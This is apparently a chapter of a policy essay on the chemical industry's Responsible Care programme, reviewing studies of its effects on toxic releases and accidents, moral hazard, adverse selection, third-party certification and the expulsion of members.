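The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. A dozen members signed it in 1983, but several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984 a chemical release from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. That year the association made the statement a condition of membership. It later expanded the statement into six codes with 152 requirements, and doubled its fees to pay for the programme.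 The association also hoped the programme would forestall stricter regulation.

The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version of Responsible Care in 1988, according to *Environmental Ethics*, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 practices for preventing pollution and accidents, protecting workers, preparing for emergencies and overseeing distributors and customers.

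The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, members at first had no deadline, and only a consultant who added up the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline of December 1999 and began reporting laggards by name to a board committee. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it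 had never expelled anyone.

From 1994, members could ask for an outside review, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers might check whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox used the government's Toxics Release Inventory to study 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

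King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the government's thresholds for reporting spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year. A plant that released more than this counted as dirty for its type, and it counted as improving if the gap shrank the next year.

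In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if they were large and well known, but also if their plants polluted more than others of their type. Over the next six years, members did not improve faster than non-members. By one estimate, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their releases rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while the members' rate rose by about 2.

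The industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by almost half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful without a comparison group. The Canadian association reported that its members' emissions fell even further, by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues thought Responsible Care had helped to spread the cuts beyond a few leading companies, but they also credited government reporting rules, legal limits and separate voluntary schemes.

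King and Lenox had three years of data from before the programme, unlike the researchers who scored AI companies on their White House promises. Even so, their study is weak evidence that joining made companies worse. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. Few companies joined or left during the years studied, so this test relied on a small number of cases. Members may also have appeared to pollute more in 1990 because they reported their releases more carefully.

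The study covered only toxic releases, and other parts of the programme may have worked better. Nash described interviews at 16 medium-sized members. All of them had begun to audit the safety of the companies that transported their chemicals, and most had also involved their employees more in relations with the local community.

### How a polluter gains by joining

A company with a poor record can use membership as protection against lawsuits. If a neighbour sues, the company can argue that it was not negligent because it followed the industry's accepted practices. This works as long as outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did.

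Suppose a dirty company expects to lose 10 units a year to lawsuits, inspections and protests. Cleaning up would cost 6 units a year and reduce those losses to 2. Membership costs 2 units and halves whatever losses remain. If nobody checks on members, the company's total yearly costs are:

| | Stays dirty | Cleans up |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | 10 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Member | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 |

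Without the programme, the company would clean up, because it would lose 8 units by doing so and 10 by staying dirty. Once it can join, it loses least by becoming a member and staying dirty. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that protected companies take less care. A company that is already clean has no reason to join, because it would lose 2 units outside the programme and 3 as a member. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the programme attracts the wrong members.

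If the association expelled any member that stayed dirty, the option costing 7 would disappear. The dirty company would then do best by staying out and cleaning up.

A scheme full of polluters would soon stop protecting its members' reputations. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, suggested that large companies such as Dow and DuPont kept Responsible Care credible. The industry's bad name hurt them more than others, so the programme was worth their effort even if some members did little. King and Lenox's finding that the membership was dirtier in 1990 fits this account, although pollution figures cannot show why any particular company joined.

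### Separating the programme's effect from the choice to join

Companies that found it hard to reduce pollution may have joined to learn from others. Their slow progress would then partly reflect the problems they started with, so a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to correct for this by using the fact that a company usually joins with all its plants at once.

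In the study's example, local pressure forces a Dow plant in New Jersey to cut its pollution. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the required work. This makes Dow's plant in Louisiana more likely to join, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If many plants join for reasons like this, researchers can estimate how membership affects a plant's pollution without confusing that effect with the plant's own reasons for wanting cover or help. Statisticians call the outside influence, here the pressure in New Jersey, an instrumental variable.

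The final version of the study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of cuts.

This method also has a weakness, because it assumes that Dow learns nothing in New Jersey that it can cheaply use in Louisiana. Statistical tests can cast doubt on this assumption but cannot prove it. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found no clear average effect. Together, the two studies are much better evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce toxic releases than that it increased them.

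### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found that the programme did much better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

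The larger estimate uses pressure from pollution regulators to explain why companies joined. If companies under that pressure also took more care over safety, the estimate would include some of the regulators' effect as well as Responsible Care's. But both estimates suggest that the programme helped, and critics of self-regulation should take them seriously.

Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A manager who learns a safer way to run a reactor has good reason to use it even if nobody checks. In the terms used earlier, preventing accidents may have been closer to a Stag Hunt and reducing pollution closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The studies did not test this explanation.

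### Certification and the industry's reply

The industry's main reply was that its critics had studied an old version of the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new mandatory security programme. He added that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind.

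This defence was partly fair, since King and Lenox's data ended in 1996. The trade journalist Nick Basta also defended the programme, calling its development "remarkable" and contrasting its compulsory compliance and auditing with the voluntary measures in other industries. But neither defence showed that members had begun to reduce pollution faster than non-members.

From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor, which allowed researchers to test whether compulsory certification reduced pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared toxic releases at members' plants before and after the change with those at other chemical plants. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,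 examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found no statistically significant average effect on accidents either.

Despite these results, certification may have had an effect that was too small or too uneven to detect. Members that knew the requirement was coming may also have improved before 2005, which would make the change afterwards look smaller.

Still, the results suggest that outside audits alone may not fix a weak programme. A plant can have a management system in perfect order without reducing its releases, just as an auditor under the White House accord could truthfully report that an alarm works even though it is badly set.

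King was more hopeful about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The certification studies' findings on releases and accidents give that claim little support.

### When an association expels members

Lenox and Nash tested whether a real threat of expulsion changes who joins. They compared four trade-association programmes using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary, dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. Unlike the less successful programmes, those that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

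That is what the example above would predict, but Lenox presented the link as speculation. There were only four programmes, and they differed in other ways. Textile makers, for instance, could belong to their association without joining its environmental programme. Those that did join tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes of conduct.

The chemical distributors' association shows how expulsion can work in practice. It started its own programme in 1991 and suspended several members that missed the first deadline for assessing themselves. All of them later met the requirements and rejoined. In 1995 the association ended the memberships of three companies that refused to send their policies to an outside checker, and it ended another nine after making on-site audits compulsory in 1998.

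Distributors accepted this discipline partly because Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to review the distributors they used, so a distributor with a poor record could lose its source of chemicals. Many distributors were also tired of a different audit for every manufacturer and wanted a single one that all would accept. Nash suggested that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners, but noted that nobody had yet tested whether the distributors' stricter rules produced better environmental results.

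Manufacturers had less to fear from expulsion, because they could keep making and selling chemicals. The Canadian association asked one member to leave for neglecting its duty to consult the public, but it did not automatically remove companies that broke the law. In 1995, one member, Tioxide, received what was then the largest penalty imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation. Officials of the programme admitted that keeping such companies could damage its credibility. But expelling one would end their influence over it, and its next accident would still hurt the reputation of every remaining member.
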